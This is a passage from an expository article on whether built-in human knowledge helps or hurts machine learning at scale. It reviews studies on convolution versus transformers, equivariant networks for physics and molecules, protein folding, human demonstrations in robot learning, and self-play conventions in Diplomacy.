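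Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, then tested convolution with amounts of computation close to those used for the strongest transformers. They trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images, varying mainly the size of the network and the length of training. The error followed a power law, falling as computation increased, as it does for language models. After further training on ImageNet, the largest network matched transformers that used similar amounts of computation.

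| Network | Type | Training cost (TPU-v4 core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

Augmenting the images differently in the last stage raised the NFNet's score to 90.4%. The comparison is not exact, because Smith and colleagues took the transformers' scores from earlier papers, in which the networks were trained on a 3-billion-image version of the collection. The training compute figures are also estimates, and the NFNets were designed for the chip they were measured on. But if convolution seriously limited performance, the effect should have been visible with this much compute.

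CoAtNet, a hybrid network, had already done better than any network in the table. It combines convolution with attention, the transformer's method of passing information between patches. *CoAtNet* (2021) reports 90.88% on ImageNet for the largest version.

Smith and colleagues nevertheless see their result as support for the bitter lesson, because data and computation mattered far more than the choice between two sensible designs. They are right about where researchers should put their effort, but the result counts against the claim that built-in knowledge lowers final performance. Convolution may be harmless because its assumption of locality is easy to overcome. Each layer combines only nearby information, but after many layers a single unit can depend on the whole picture. Transformers may owe much of their popularity to other advantages, such as using the same components for pictures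 and text, even if they are no more accurate.

### Colliding objects

Photographs only roughly obey the assumptions behind convolution, since the sky is usually at the top. Physics offers cleaner tests because some of its symmetries are exact. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) used simulated scenes in which three to ten solid objects fall and collide. The network takes the objects at two moments as input and predicts the position of every corner of their surfaces at the next moment.

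One network was a standard transformer. The other had a similar design, but its internal quantities included geometric objects such as points, directions and rotations, so if the scene was rotated, shifted or reflected, its predictions always changed in the same way. Both networks had some physical knowledge built in. They ignored the order in which the surfaces were listed, and they moved each object as a rigid whole, which improved the results substantially in early trials.

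Brehmer and colleagues trained both at budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and fitted a curve to the best results of each:

- standard transformer: error = 1.03 / C^0.268
- equivariant transformer: error = 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network's error was about half the standard transformer's at every compute budget tested. The standard transformer's fitted exponent is slightly larger, but the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap almost completely (0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267), so the curves may never cross. If the fitted exponents are exact, the curves cross where C^0.032 ≈ 7.4, or C ≈ 10²⁷, which is 100 million times the largest budget tested.

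On the fitted curve, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. Some of the equivariant network's advantage disappears in practice, because it used the hardware less efficiently. Two networks with the same number of operations could differ by as much as a factor of ten in training time. With the software used in the study, a developer who paid for computing by the hour might therefore have gained little from the symmetry.

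Building in the symmetry also reduced the amount of data needed. The equivariant network's lead grew when there were fewer distinct training examples. Training the standard transformer on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the examples closed the gap, but only after thousands of passes through the data.

### Forces between atoms

Chemists simulate molecules by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny step, and repeating this millions of times. Calculating the forces from quantum mechanics is very slow. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a neural network trained on many such calculations to predict the forces and the energy. Until recently, nearly all the best of these networks had rotational symmetry built in.

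In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that geometric structure became more valuable with scale. They trained four kinds of network, each in many sizes, on 34 million molecular structures. All four use message passing, in which atoms repeatedly exchange information with their neighbours, but they represent geometry differently. The exponent in the table shows how quickly error falls as computation increases.

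| Network | Built-in geometry | Exponent | Fall in error with ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | None | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | More detailed directional patterns | 0.403 | 60% |

On the fitted curves, the plain network's error is 1.3 times that of eSEN at 10¹⁵ operations and 4.4 times at 10¹⁷. One pair of curves crosses. GemNet-OC has lower error than eSEN at the smallest budgets, but eSEN, which has the more elaborate geometry, overtakes it at roughly 10¹⁶ operations. The ranking of exponents was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations, so the specialised networks' slower arithmetic did not cancel their advantage.

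Training the plain network to respect the symmetry did not give it this benefit. In one experiment, the researchers penalized the network when its predictions did not rotate with the molecule. This used five rotated copies of each structure and took six times as much computation, but the error fell no faster as computation increased. When the plain network trained for 100 passes over a small data set, rotated copies prevented overfitting, but eSEN's lead still grew.

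It is less clear that symmetry itself caused the steeper curves. GemNet-OC and eSEN both build in rotational symmetry, yet eSEN's exponent is much larger, so other design features must matter a great deal. The plain network may also have been a weak baseline. Its results got worse with more layers, while the equivariant networks kept improving up to 12 layers or more. The researchers had also wanted to include ordinary transformers, but training them at larger sizes was unstable.

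Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, succeeded in training a model with no built-in rotational symmetry and no list of which atoms are neighbours. They used the design of the language model Llama 2 and gave it the atoms' types and coordinates. The largest version had a billion weights. They compared it with a version of eSEN with only 6 million, using the same 4 million training structures and similar amounts of computation.

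| Measure | Transformer | eSEN |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in energy (meV) | 118 | 130 |
| Average error in forces (meV/Å) | 18.4 | 13.0 |
| Time to process 100 atoms (ms) | 17.2 | 26.3 |

The transformer's energy error was 9% smaller than eSEN's, but its force error was 41% larger, and simulations depend on the forces. In short simulations of ten molecules, the transformer's distances between atoms still matched those from a larger reference model more closely than eSEN's did. The transformer was also faster, despite having over 150 times as many weights, because chips and software are well adapted to its operations.

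When the researchers then rotated a molecule, the network's predicted forces rotated with it almost exactly, with an average similarity above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. This required training on rotated copies, so people still supplied the symmetry through the data. In the early layers, the weight between two atoms fell off roughly as 1/r², where r is the distance between them, as electric force does. In later layers it fell off more like 1/r, as electric energy does.

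These results conflict less with those of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh than the papers' titles suggest. Kreiman and colleagues compared the two designs at only one budget, so they did not measure which design's error falls faster as the budget grows. Their transformer improved along a power law up to a billion weights, with no sign of levelling off. Training this transformer and eSEN at several much larger budgets would show whether the gap in force error narrows.

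### The dispute in 2026

Larger experiments have since strengthened the case that developers can leave rotational symmetry out. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that networks without it can match the best equivariant ones in accuracy and speed. They needed more passes through the training data, but each pass took less compute, which largely offset the extra passes.

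Creed and colleagues reviewed the field in June 2026 and called the choice between building in equivariance and learning it "an ongoing debate". They write that building it in gives physical consistency and better results from small data sets, while learning it needs less computation and is easier to scale to very large networks. They add that equivariance often no longer looks more efficient once researchers account for the extra weights it adds. Some researchers also suspect that the constraint makes networks harder to train, in which case a true assumption could lower final performance, but Creed and colleagues found little clear evidence of this in realistic models.

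Results so far range from a large benefit to no difference. No experiment shows that rotational symmetry by itself made a fully trained network less accurate. The closest evidence is that the transformer predicted energies better than eSEN, but the two also differed in size and in how much of each atom's surroundings they could use. If developers abandon equivariance, it will most likely be because of the computing time it requires.

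### From AlphaFold 2 to SimpleFold

Protein folding is the problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made a breakthrough in accuracy with a highly specialised network, which contained several kinds of human knowledge:

- It compared the protein with related ones from other species. Amino acids that change together over evolution are often in contact, so these comparisons contain clues about shape.
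- It kept a separate record for every pair of amino acids. "Triangle updates" adjusted these records in groups of three, since the distances among three points have to be consistent.
- It used equivariant components to turn this information into a structure.

AlphaFold 3 dropped the equivariance. Brehmer and colleagues report that its developers found no benefit from it and instead trained an ordinary network on rotated copies of the data. But AlphaFold 3 kept the pair records and the triangle updates. It also had a different training method and a wider task that included proteins bound to other molecules, so its success does not isolate the effect of dropping equivariance.

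*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, removed much more. Its network consists of general-purpose transformer blocks, with no triangle updates, no records for pairs and no comparison with related proteins. It starts from random positions for all the atoms and moves them step by step into a predicted structure. The table gives average TM-scores, which measure how well the predicted overall shape matches the real one, with 1 being a perfect match. CASP14 is the harder of the two test sets.

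| Model | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million weights | 0.803 | 0.611 |

SimpleFold is close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier proteins and far behind on the harder ones, in CASP14. AlphaFold 2's lead there probably comes more from its comparisons with related proteins than from its specialised geometry. ESMFold has AlphaFold 2's records for pairs but, like SimpleFold, gets its information about the sequence from a language model trained on proteins. ESMFold scores similarly to SimpleFold on both sets, which suggests that the geometry adds little when the input is the same. The comparisons supply information about the particular protein that a better network can't simply work out from the sequence. They help little with "orphan" proteins, which have few known relatives,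 and Wang and colleagues note that methods based on language models tend to do better on these.

SimpleFold improved steadily with size, and most on the harder proteins, so a larger version might narrow the gap. However, it still gained specialised knowledge through its training data. Its largest version trained on about 9 million structures, of which only about 160,000 came from experiments. Nearly all the others were predictions from earlier models, including AlphaFold 2. SimpleFold therefore learned from the output of networks that had the structure it left out, much as a small language model can learn from R1's solutions. Wang and colleagues show that a general network can represent this knowledge, but they don't show that it could have reached the same level from experimental data alone.

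The training objective for AlphaFold 2 was also based on the assumption that each protein has one correct structure. This suits the standard tests, but proteins change shape. When Wang and colleagues compared predicted variation in shape with detailed simulations, the correlation was 0.10 for AlphaFold 2 and 0.44 for SimpleFold, which can generate many structures for the same protein. But when other researchers retrained AlphaFold 2 to generate varied structures and then trained it on simulation data, the correlation rose to 0.48, slightly above the 0.45 for SimpleFold after similar training. Later training could therefore remove this limit without replacing the specialised network.

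### Exact laws and useful approximations

Rotational symmetry is a fact about physics, while many other built-in assumptions are estimates of what will matter and may exclude good solutions. But a symmetry is exact only if the network's input includes everything that affects the outcome. In the experiment with colliding objects, the researchers had to give the network the direction of gravity and rotate that direction together with the scene. Without this input, an equivariant network could not have predicted which way unsupported objects would fall.

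Most interatomic potentials leave out interactions between atoms farther apart than a fixed cutoff, often between 6 and 12 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The cutoff is an estimate of the distance at which atoms stop affecting each other. It keeps the amount of computation proportional to the number of atoms, whereas comparing every pair makes it grow with the square of that number. This works well for many materials, but Creed and colleagues list cases where it fails. Some short-range models describe a liquid accurately but not its vapour, and others cannot describe two charged fragments as they move apart.

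Kreiman and colleagues' transformer had no distance cutoff. Its early layers gave little weight to atoms beyond roughly the distance that experts had chosen, so the experts' estimate was good on average. In later layers, the range grew when an atom was far from its neighbours, and a few parts of the network gave more weight to distant atoms than to close ones. Human designers would have found it hard to specify these patterns in advance. A good estimate can therefore still leave out something useful, but the transformer had a larger force error, so the added freedom had not yet produced a better model overall.

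Experts can also overestimate how much structure a problem needs. Researchers had concluded that a model of some systems, such as salt clusters or gold on magnesium oxide, must explicitly calculate how electric charge redistributes. Creed and colleagues report that sufficiently flexible networks now pass the same tests without that calculation. Even some networks that cut off direct interactions between distant atoms pass, provided that information can travel far enough through the network.

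Energy conservation is another exact law, and leaving it out has caused more trouble than leaving out rotational symmetry. A network can predict the energy and derive each force from how the energy changes when an atom moves, which guarantees that the forces conserve energy. It can also predict the forces directly, which makes training faster. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* found that direct predictions often gave worse results in use, even when their test-set errors were no larger. Slight violations of the law hardly affect the average error on single predictions, but they can add up over a simulation with hundreds of thousands of steps.

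A practical solution is to add the law of energy conservation late in training. Kreiman and colleagues first trained their transformer to predict forces directly, then trained it further to derive them from the energy. In simulations of five molecules, the retrained network conserved energy, while the energy drifted noticeably with a network that predicted forces directly. Developers usually give a system human knowledge at the start and let later training revise it, but here the constraint was added after much of the computationally demanding training was complete.

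## Robots: demonstrations when trials are costly

A network that predicts the forces between atoms can learn from millions of stored calculations, but a robot that learns by trial and error has to carry out each attempt physically. A robot arm that made one attempt every 20 seconds, day and night, would need about three years to make 4.9 million attempts, the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day training run. Someone may also have to put the objects back after each attempt, and mistakes can damage equipment. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues report that one of their robots swung its base into a cabinet and another hit a camera with its elbow.

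Success can also be hard to detect. The rules of Go determine who won, but a robot may have to judge from camera images whether a memory card is fully in its slot. Simulators avoid many of these problems because they can reset a scene instantly and score every attempt, but they are imperfect copies of the world. In *ReSkill*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) developed robot programs for eight household tasks in simulated versions of real scenes. The programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials but only 62 of 80 on the real robot, where reflections sometimes caused vision errors and blocks slipped from the grippers.

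### A planned path in drone racing

Human knowledge is more attractive when trials are expensive, but it can still lower final performance, as it did in drone racing. A racing drone has to fly through a series of gates in order as fast as possible. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared RL with optimal control, which uses a mathematical model of the drone to choose its commands. Computing the fastest possible flight takes hours, so engineers usually divide the problem by planning a path in advance and using a controller to keep the drone close to it during the flight.

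The researchers tested two controllers of this kind. Trajectory tracking follows a plan that fixes where the drone should be at every moment, while contouring control follows a path but chooses its own timing. The RL policy had no planned path. Its reward at each step was

r = d_before − d_after − 0.01‖ω‖

where d is the distance to the centre of the next gate and ω is the drone's rate of rotation. A crash cost 10 points, and finishing the race earned 10. Flying away from a gate and back gains nothing, so the drone can't profit from going in circles as the simulated bicycle did.

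The table gives the average lap time and the success rate.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | No successes | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | No successes | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

All three methods used the simple model for planning or training. In that simulator, trajectory tracking was the fastest when it succeeded. But a plan for the fastest flight uses all the power the motors have, which leaves none for correcting errors. On a real drone, air resistance and falling battery voltage push the drone off its plan, and the controller aims for positions the drone can no longer reach. Earlier teams had made optimal control reliable by limiting thrust or tuning the controller by hand, but their laps took 6.12 and 5.8 seconds.

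Song and colleagues also tested whether RL was simply better at optimising. When they trained it to follow the planned trajectory, it did so less accurately than optimal control, and both failed in the realistic simulator. When they instead rewarded the same RL algorithm for progress toward the gates, it passed every gate in that simulator. They concluded that RL won because "it optimizes a better objective".

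This is good evidence that a human design lowered final performance, since the RL algorithm stayed the same and only the objective changed. More training would only have made the policy follow a flawed plan more closely. The case also fits the conditional view, because the plan ruled out good responses to disturbances, the controller could not abandon it, practice was easy to get in simulation, and lap times and crashes made the loss in performance easy to see.

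People still wrote the better system's reward and chose which properties of the simulated drone to vary during training, but the system needed no demonstrations. After ten minutes of training in simulation, it beat three champion pilots, flying a shorter route and passing closer to the edges of the gates. It had the advantage of almost perfect position measurements from a motion-capture system, and it reacted faster than the pilots.

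### Learning on a real robot in a few hours

Robots that assemble objects face a harder learning problem. Contact between parts is difficult to simulate, and there may be no reward until the part is in place. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robots directly on such tasks with a system called HIL-SERL. It works as follows:

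1. A person operates the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A network learns to tell them apart from camera images, and its judgement becomes the reward.
2. The person gives 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task.
3. The robot practises with RL. Half of the data in each training step comes from the person and half from the robot's practice.
4. If the robot gets stuck, the person takes over for a moment with a 3D mouse. These corrections join the human data, and the person makes fewer of them as the robot improves.

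For most tasks, Luo and colleagues compared this system with imitation learning that had the same number of practice attempts and a similar number of demonstrations and corrections. They tested each method 100 times per task.

| Task | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time, imitation | Time, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Clipping a cable | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
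| Assembling a car dashboard | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Average, all tasks | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 s | 5.4 s |

Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours to learn, though the timing belt took six. RL improved both reliability and speed because the robot could learn from its own failures and because discounting favours quicker success. Imitation alone gives no reward for working faster than the demonstrator. Adding demonstrations didn't make imitation more reliable at flipping an object in a pan, where the robot succeeded 47% of the time after 20 demonstrations and 46% after 200.

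Luo and colleagues then removed some of the human help on three tasks. They also tested DAPG, an older RL method that keeps pulling the robot's actions toward the demonstrations.

| Method | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL with no demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RL with 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| DAPG with 200 demonstrations | 8% | 18% | 72% |
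| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Human data therefore determined whether the robot learned these tasks at all in the time available. The aim was to test what a robot can learn in a few hours, so the zeros don't show that RL alone would fail after months of practice.

In the DAPG results, the robot did much worse on the memory card and flipping tasks when training kept pulling it toward the demonstrations than when it was free to depart from them. On the dashboard task, where the freer method never succeeded, the pull helped a little. The two methods differ in other ways too, but this pattern is what one would expect if demonstrations are most useful before the robot first succeeds and can restrict it afterwards.

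Developers still use this combination of human data and practice. *ReF-HIL* (September 2026) reports training a different robot arm on five tasks, starting each with 20 successful human demonstrations and continuing with human corrections.

*OneDemo* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) relies much more heavily on a single demonstration. The system divides the recorded movement into stages, such as reaching for an object and carrying it. RL determines only how long each stage lasts and how to shift or rotate the movement to fit the objects' new positions, so each attempt requires a few decisions instead of hundreds of motor commands. On 15 simulated tasks, the best policies succeeded 92.7% of the time on average, after about 53,700 steps of practice. Replaying the movement with only a simple adjustment for the objects' positions succeeded 67.3% of the time.

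OneDemo permanently limits the robot to adjusting the recorded movement. This might explain why the robot succeeded only 56.8% of the time at pulling an object with a stick. Qian and colleagues' results show that one demonstration can make learning fast, but they did not train the same learner without the limit, so we cannot tell whether the limit lowered final performance.

### Demonstrators less capable than the robot

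A demonstration may be poor because of the controls, even if the person knows exactly what to do. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, collected demonstrations with a joystick that moved a robot arm along only one axis at a time, so the demonstrations were slow and jerky even though the arm could move smoothly in several directions at once. A robot that imitated them took 100 seconds to pick up an object and put it down, while one trained with the researchers' own method took 12 seconds.

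Their method uses demonstrations to learn what progress looks like, without copying the actions. A network assigns each situation s a value f(s), which is close to 1 near the goal and smaller further away. In a demonstration that reaches the goal at step T, the target value at step t is δ^(T−t), where δ is a number between 0 and 1. The reward for moving from one situation to the next is

r = f(s_{t+1}) − f(s_t)

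The intermediate values cancel over a whole attempt, as with potential-based shaping. The total rewards for a slow and a fast route to the goal therefore differ only because of discounting, which favours the fast one.

But the network also needs sensible values for situations that never appear in the demonstrations. An earlier method pushed those values toward zero, which made the robot less likely to try shortcuts. Li and colleagues instead find two points in one of the robot's attempts at which the network's estimates have low uncertainty, and fill in the values between them. In a simple grid world, the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically, and went around the edge. The learner could also move diagonally. Of the methods tested, only the one from Li and colleagues found the diagonal shortcut.

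The same demonstrations therefore led to very different final speeds, depending on whether the robot copied the actions, along with the limits of the joystick, or learned the goal. Learning the goal requires a task with a clear end state. It would be harder to apply to a task such as keeping a room tidy, where no final moment marks success.

### Human help with difficult grasps

Demonstrations can also fix problems that RL has caused. In *Correcting Persistent Failures in Point-Cloud Grasping Policies using Human Demonstrations*, Unni Krishnan, Rengarajan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot hand to pick up objects. It first learned to imitate grasps from Contact-GraspNet, an existing program, and then trained with RL. RL made it much better at picking up new objects on average, but worse at some difficult ones.

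The researchers collected 153 object positions in which the hand had lifted the object at most once in six tries. They made 82 available for demonstrations and kept the other 71 hidden. One researcher put on a virtual-reality headset and picked up the objects by hand, producing 58 usable demonstrations in 32 minutes. The robot learned only where the person's fingers had touched the object and chose its own angle of approach. The incentive to imitate these points was gradually removed over about the first quarter of training.

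| Training | New objects, upright | New objects, tilted | Demonstrated hard cases | Hidden hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating Contact-GraspNet | 58.6% | 62.7% | 37.3% | 33.1% |
| Then RL | 83.1% | 80.2% | 24.0% | 23.2% |
| Then RL with human demonstrations | 85.2% | 80.9% | 45.2% | 33.6% |

Compared with RL alone, adding demonstrations raised success by 21 percentage points on the demonstrated cases and 10 on the hidden ones, though the gain on the hidden cases only brought the robot back to its level before RL. Demonstrations made no clear difference on new objects. They also did not speed up learning, since the robot with demonstrations was slightly behind the one trained by RL alone at the first test and level with it at the next.

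The hidden cases also exaggerate the benefit, because the researchers chose them from the failures of the RL-only robots. Another robot trained with RL alone scored 26.1% on these cases, which reduces the gain to 7.5 points. It scored 21.2% on the demonstrated cases, so the gain there remains large. But the robots with demonstrations also practised those cases more often, which may account for some of the improvement.

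The grasps may not have had to come from a person. Of the 82 positions available for demonstrations, the person found reliable grasps for 58, while a random search with 32 attempts per position found working grasps for 54. Repeating the training with the grasps from the random search would show whether human knowledge added anything beyond a set of good examples.

Unni Krishnan and colleagues also have some evidence that stronger imitation hurts performance. In an earlier experiment with different objects, they had the robot imitate a demonstration every time one came up. This pulled it away from grasps that already worked and made it worse on hard cases.

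### Robots programmed by coding agents

In some recent systems, a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) replaces RL. It writes a program to control the robot, watches what goes wrong, and revises the program. ReSkill does this with Claude Opus 5.5. Sun and colleagues tested the value of a single demonstration on four simulated tasks. They gave the demonstration to one agent and withheld it from others that started at the same time.

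| Task | First success, with / without | Success on all 8 development layouts, with / without | Best test result, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a tower | 0.7 h / 3.6 h | 4.5 h / 4.2 h | 7 of 8 / 6 of 8 |
| Sorting objects | 1.5 h / 3.6 h | 4.7 h / 6.5 h | 8 of 8 / 7 of 8 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.7 h / 0.5 h | 2.1 h / 3.2 h | 7 of 8 / 8 of 8 |
| Stacking bowls | 2.9 h / 0.5 h | 4.0 h / 3.6 h | 7 of 8 / 8 of 8 |

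With the demonstration, the agent first succeeded much earlier in the two tasks with several stages. For the tower, the demonstration showed that the pillars had to go up before the long board. The agent took about as long to reach full success on the development layouts with the demonstration as without it, because it had to find and fix failures that one good example didn't contain. The best test results add up to 29 successes out of 32 both with and without a demonstration, so demonstrations had no visible effect on final performance in this experiment.

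The comparison slightly favours agents working without a demonstration, because Sun and colleagues ran two of them per task and reported the faster or better result, but ran only one agent with a demonstration. Eight test layouts are also too few to detect a small difference.

Walking and balancing tasks may depend more on recorded movement. Huang and colleagues tested their system, RAX, on seven tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. The coding agent received three demonstrations of each task, recorded while a person controlled the robot remotely. It could copy parts of the recorded movements, such as one walking cycle. The researchers then removed the recorded actions but kept the rest of the demonstrations, so the agent could still see what success looked like.

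| Task | With recorded actions | Without recorded actions |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Sitting on a sofa | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| Opening a door | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| Working at two desks | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Picking up and placing a box | 83.3% | 70.0% |
| Boxing | 100.0% | 86.7% |
| Navigating by sight | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Average | 89.8% | 81.9% |

Removing the actions lowered performance by little or nothing on three tasks and by 10 to 17 points on the other four, which involve sustained walking or contact with the whole body. This happened even though the agent got twice as many practice attempts on every task except placing the box. The agent had to work out for itself a suitable way of walking, which the recordings had supplied before.

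Without recorded actions, RAX matched the average of WB-WAM, a robot model trained on 100 demonstrations of each task. On a set of robot-arm tasks, swapping the objects' positions lowered the success rate of π0.5, a leading imitation-trained model, from 96.9% to 20.8%. The success rate of RAX's programs fell less, from 98.5% to 76.0%, before any practice on the new layouts. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, because RAX's programs measured depth and located each object again before acting. On other tasks, removing depth measurements lowered RAX's average score from 31.1% to 13.8%.

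Huang and colleagues begin their paper with a quotation from *The Bitter Lesson*, and their results support learning from experience over copying large numbers of demonstrations. But RAX started with a language model trained on human text and a separate pretrained controller that kept the humanoid balanced. On a real robot, it overloaded its wrist by lifting a bucket while squatting, and a person then taught it to stand up before lifting.

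The humanoid agent may not have reached its final performance either. With recorded actions, its success rate at the two desks rose from 25.0% after 64 practice attempts to 56.7% after 128, so it was probably still improving when practice ended. The recordings clearly raised performance for that amount of practice, but an agent without them might catch up if it practised longer.

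## Tasks where success depends on other people

Human knowledge may matter more in tasks where success depends on other people, because a system can use it to predict what those people will do. When two cars meet on a narrow road, for example, the right move for one driver depends on what the other does. This isn't a concern for a robot arm inserting a memory card, which can succeed however people would do the job. AlphaGo Zero also had opponents, but it could become superhuman without seeing a human game because Go is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

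### Why self-play works in Go

Write u(x, y) for the first player's average result when the two players use strategies x and y. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in any finite two-player zero-sum game

max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)]

If v is this common value, a first player who uses the strategy that achieves the left-hand side gets at least v on average, whatever the opponent does. In a balanced game v is equivalent to a draw, so this player cannot lose on average, even to an opponent with an unfamiliar style. Suitable self-play algorithms approach such a strategy given enough computation and memory. A game may have several of these strategies, but they all guarantee at least v, so it doesn't matter which one the system finds.

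Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that the guarantee no longer holds when success requires cooperation, even with infinite computation. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the AI chooses a move that earns it 3 points if the person replies well and 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the AI starts a joint plan worth 8 points to each player, but if the person doesn't play the expected part, both get 1, the worst possible result.

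This also explains why self-play worked for OpenAI Five. Dota 2 has ten players, but teammates share a goal and all their information, so it is equivalent to a two-player game. Self-play has also produced strong programs for six-player poker. The theory doesn't guarantee that it will work there, but the players mostly compete.

### Two populations of self-taught drivers

Suppose two cars meet on a road with no markings, and each driver keeps either to the left or to the right. Both earn 1 if they make the same choice, and both lose 1 if they make different choices and crash. If a fraction p of other drivers keep right, the average reward is

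- p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for keeping right
- (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p for keeping left

Keeping right is therefore better whenever p is above one half. If two populations train separately by self-play from random behaviour, p starts close to one half in both, and chance makes one side slightly more common in each. Training reinforces that side until everyone uses it. Suppose the first population settles on the left and the second on the right.

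| Driver from | Reward among left-keepers | Reward among right-keepers |
|---|---|---|
| Left-keeping population | 1 | −1 |
| Right-keeping population | −1 | 1 |

Each population drives perfectly among its own members but crashes every time it meets the other. More self-play wouldn't help, because each population's convention already works within that population. If a task involved ten independent conventions like this one, a self-taught system would match people on all ten in only one of every 1,024 training runs, on average. But a short recording of a person driving would show which side to use.

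### DORA in two-player and seven-player Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete to control 18 of the 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone gives orders at the same time, and one player's unit can support another player's attack. The support works only if it matches the attack exactly, so two players who would benefit from an alliance can still fail because they chose different targets. Researchers mostly use the "no-press" version, in which players cannot send messages and have to communicate through their moves.

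Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent, DORA, without data from human games or reward shaping. On each turn, a network proposes orders for every player, and a search looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own. Training then moves the network toward that equilibrium. A player often has more than 10²⁰ legal choices, so DORA finds new orders by making small changes to promising ones.

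In a two-player version, DORA was superhuman without human data, as one would hope from the theory. It averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after an adjustment for luck. However, an agent trained only to exploit DORA beat it in 90.5% of their games, which shows that DORA was still some way from the theory's ideal strategy.

The seven-player results were very different. In the table, one copy of an agent plays against six copies of another, so an equal share of the points is 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games. HumanDNVI-NPU starts from networks trained on human games and improves by self-play, but keeps using the human-trained network to propose orders during training.

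| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% |

DORA was below average among copies of SearchBot, but SearchBot did even worse among copies of DORA. DORA and HumanDNVI-NPU each did very badly among copies of the other. Two runs of DORA that differed only in their random starting points also did badly against each other. This is the clearest sign that the problem was incompatible conventions, since a lack of skill would not explain why each run did badly against the other.

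### piKL and Diplodocus

Starting from human play is not enough to solve this problem, because self-play can replace human conventions with new ones. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) retrained several agents with the same network design and tested them against a mixture of earlier agents. DORA scored 13%, and a similar agent that started from human play scored 15%. HumanDNVI-NPU, which kept more of its human training, scored 20%. In Go or Atari, it is useful that RL can overwrite what a network learned from people, but here some of what it overwrote was still needed.

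A method called piKL keeps the human conventions in place throughout. It first trains a network, τ, to imitate people. It then searches for an equilibrium in which every player is penalized, with strength λ, for moving away from τ. A similar penalty is used in training language models to keep them close to a reference policy.

The new agent, Diplodocus, models its opponents as a mixture of types with different values of λ, from 0.0001 to 0.1. If people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.05 more, a player with λ = 0.1 would choose B about 15% of the time, and one with λ = 0.0001 would almost always choose it. Diplodocus chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn. It therefore uses human data mainly to predict the other players, and is almost free to play differently from them.

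Four agents and 62 people played 200 games. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. The ranking covers the 43 people and agents that played at least five games.

| Agent | Rank | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% |
| BRBot, trained against an imitation of people | 6 | 23% |
| DORA | 32 | 13% |

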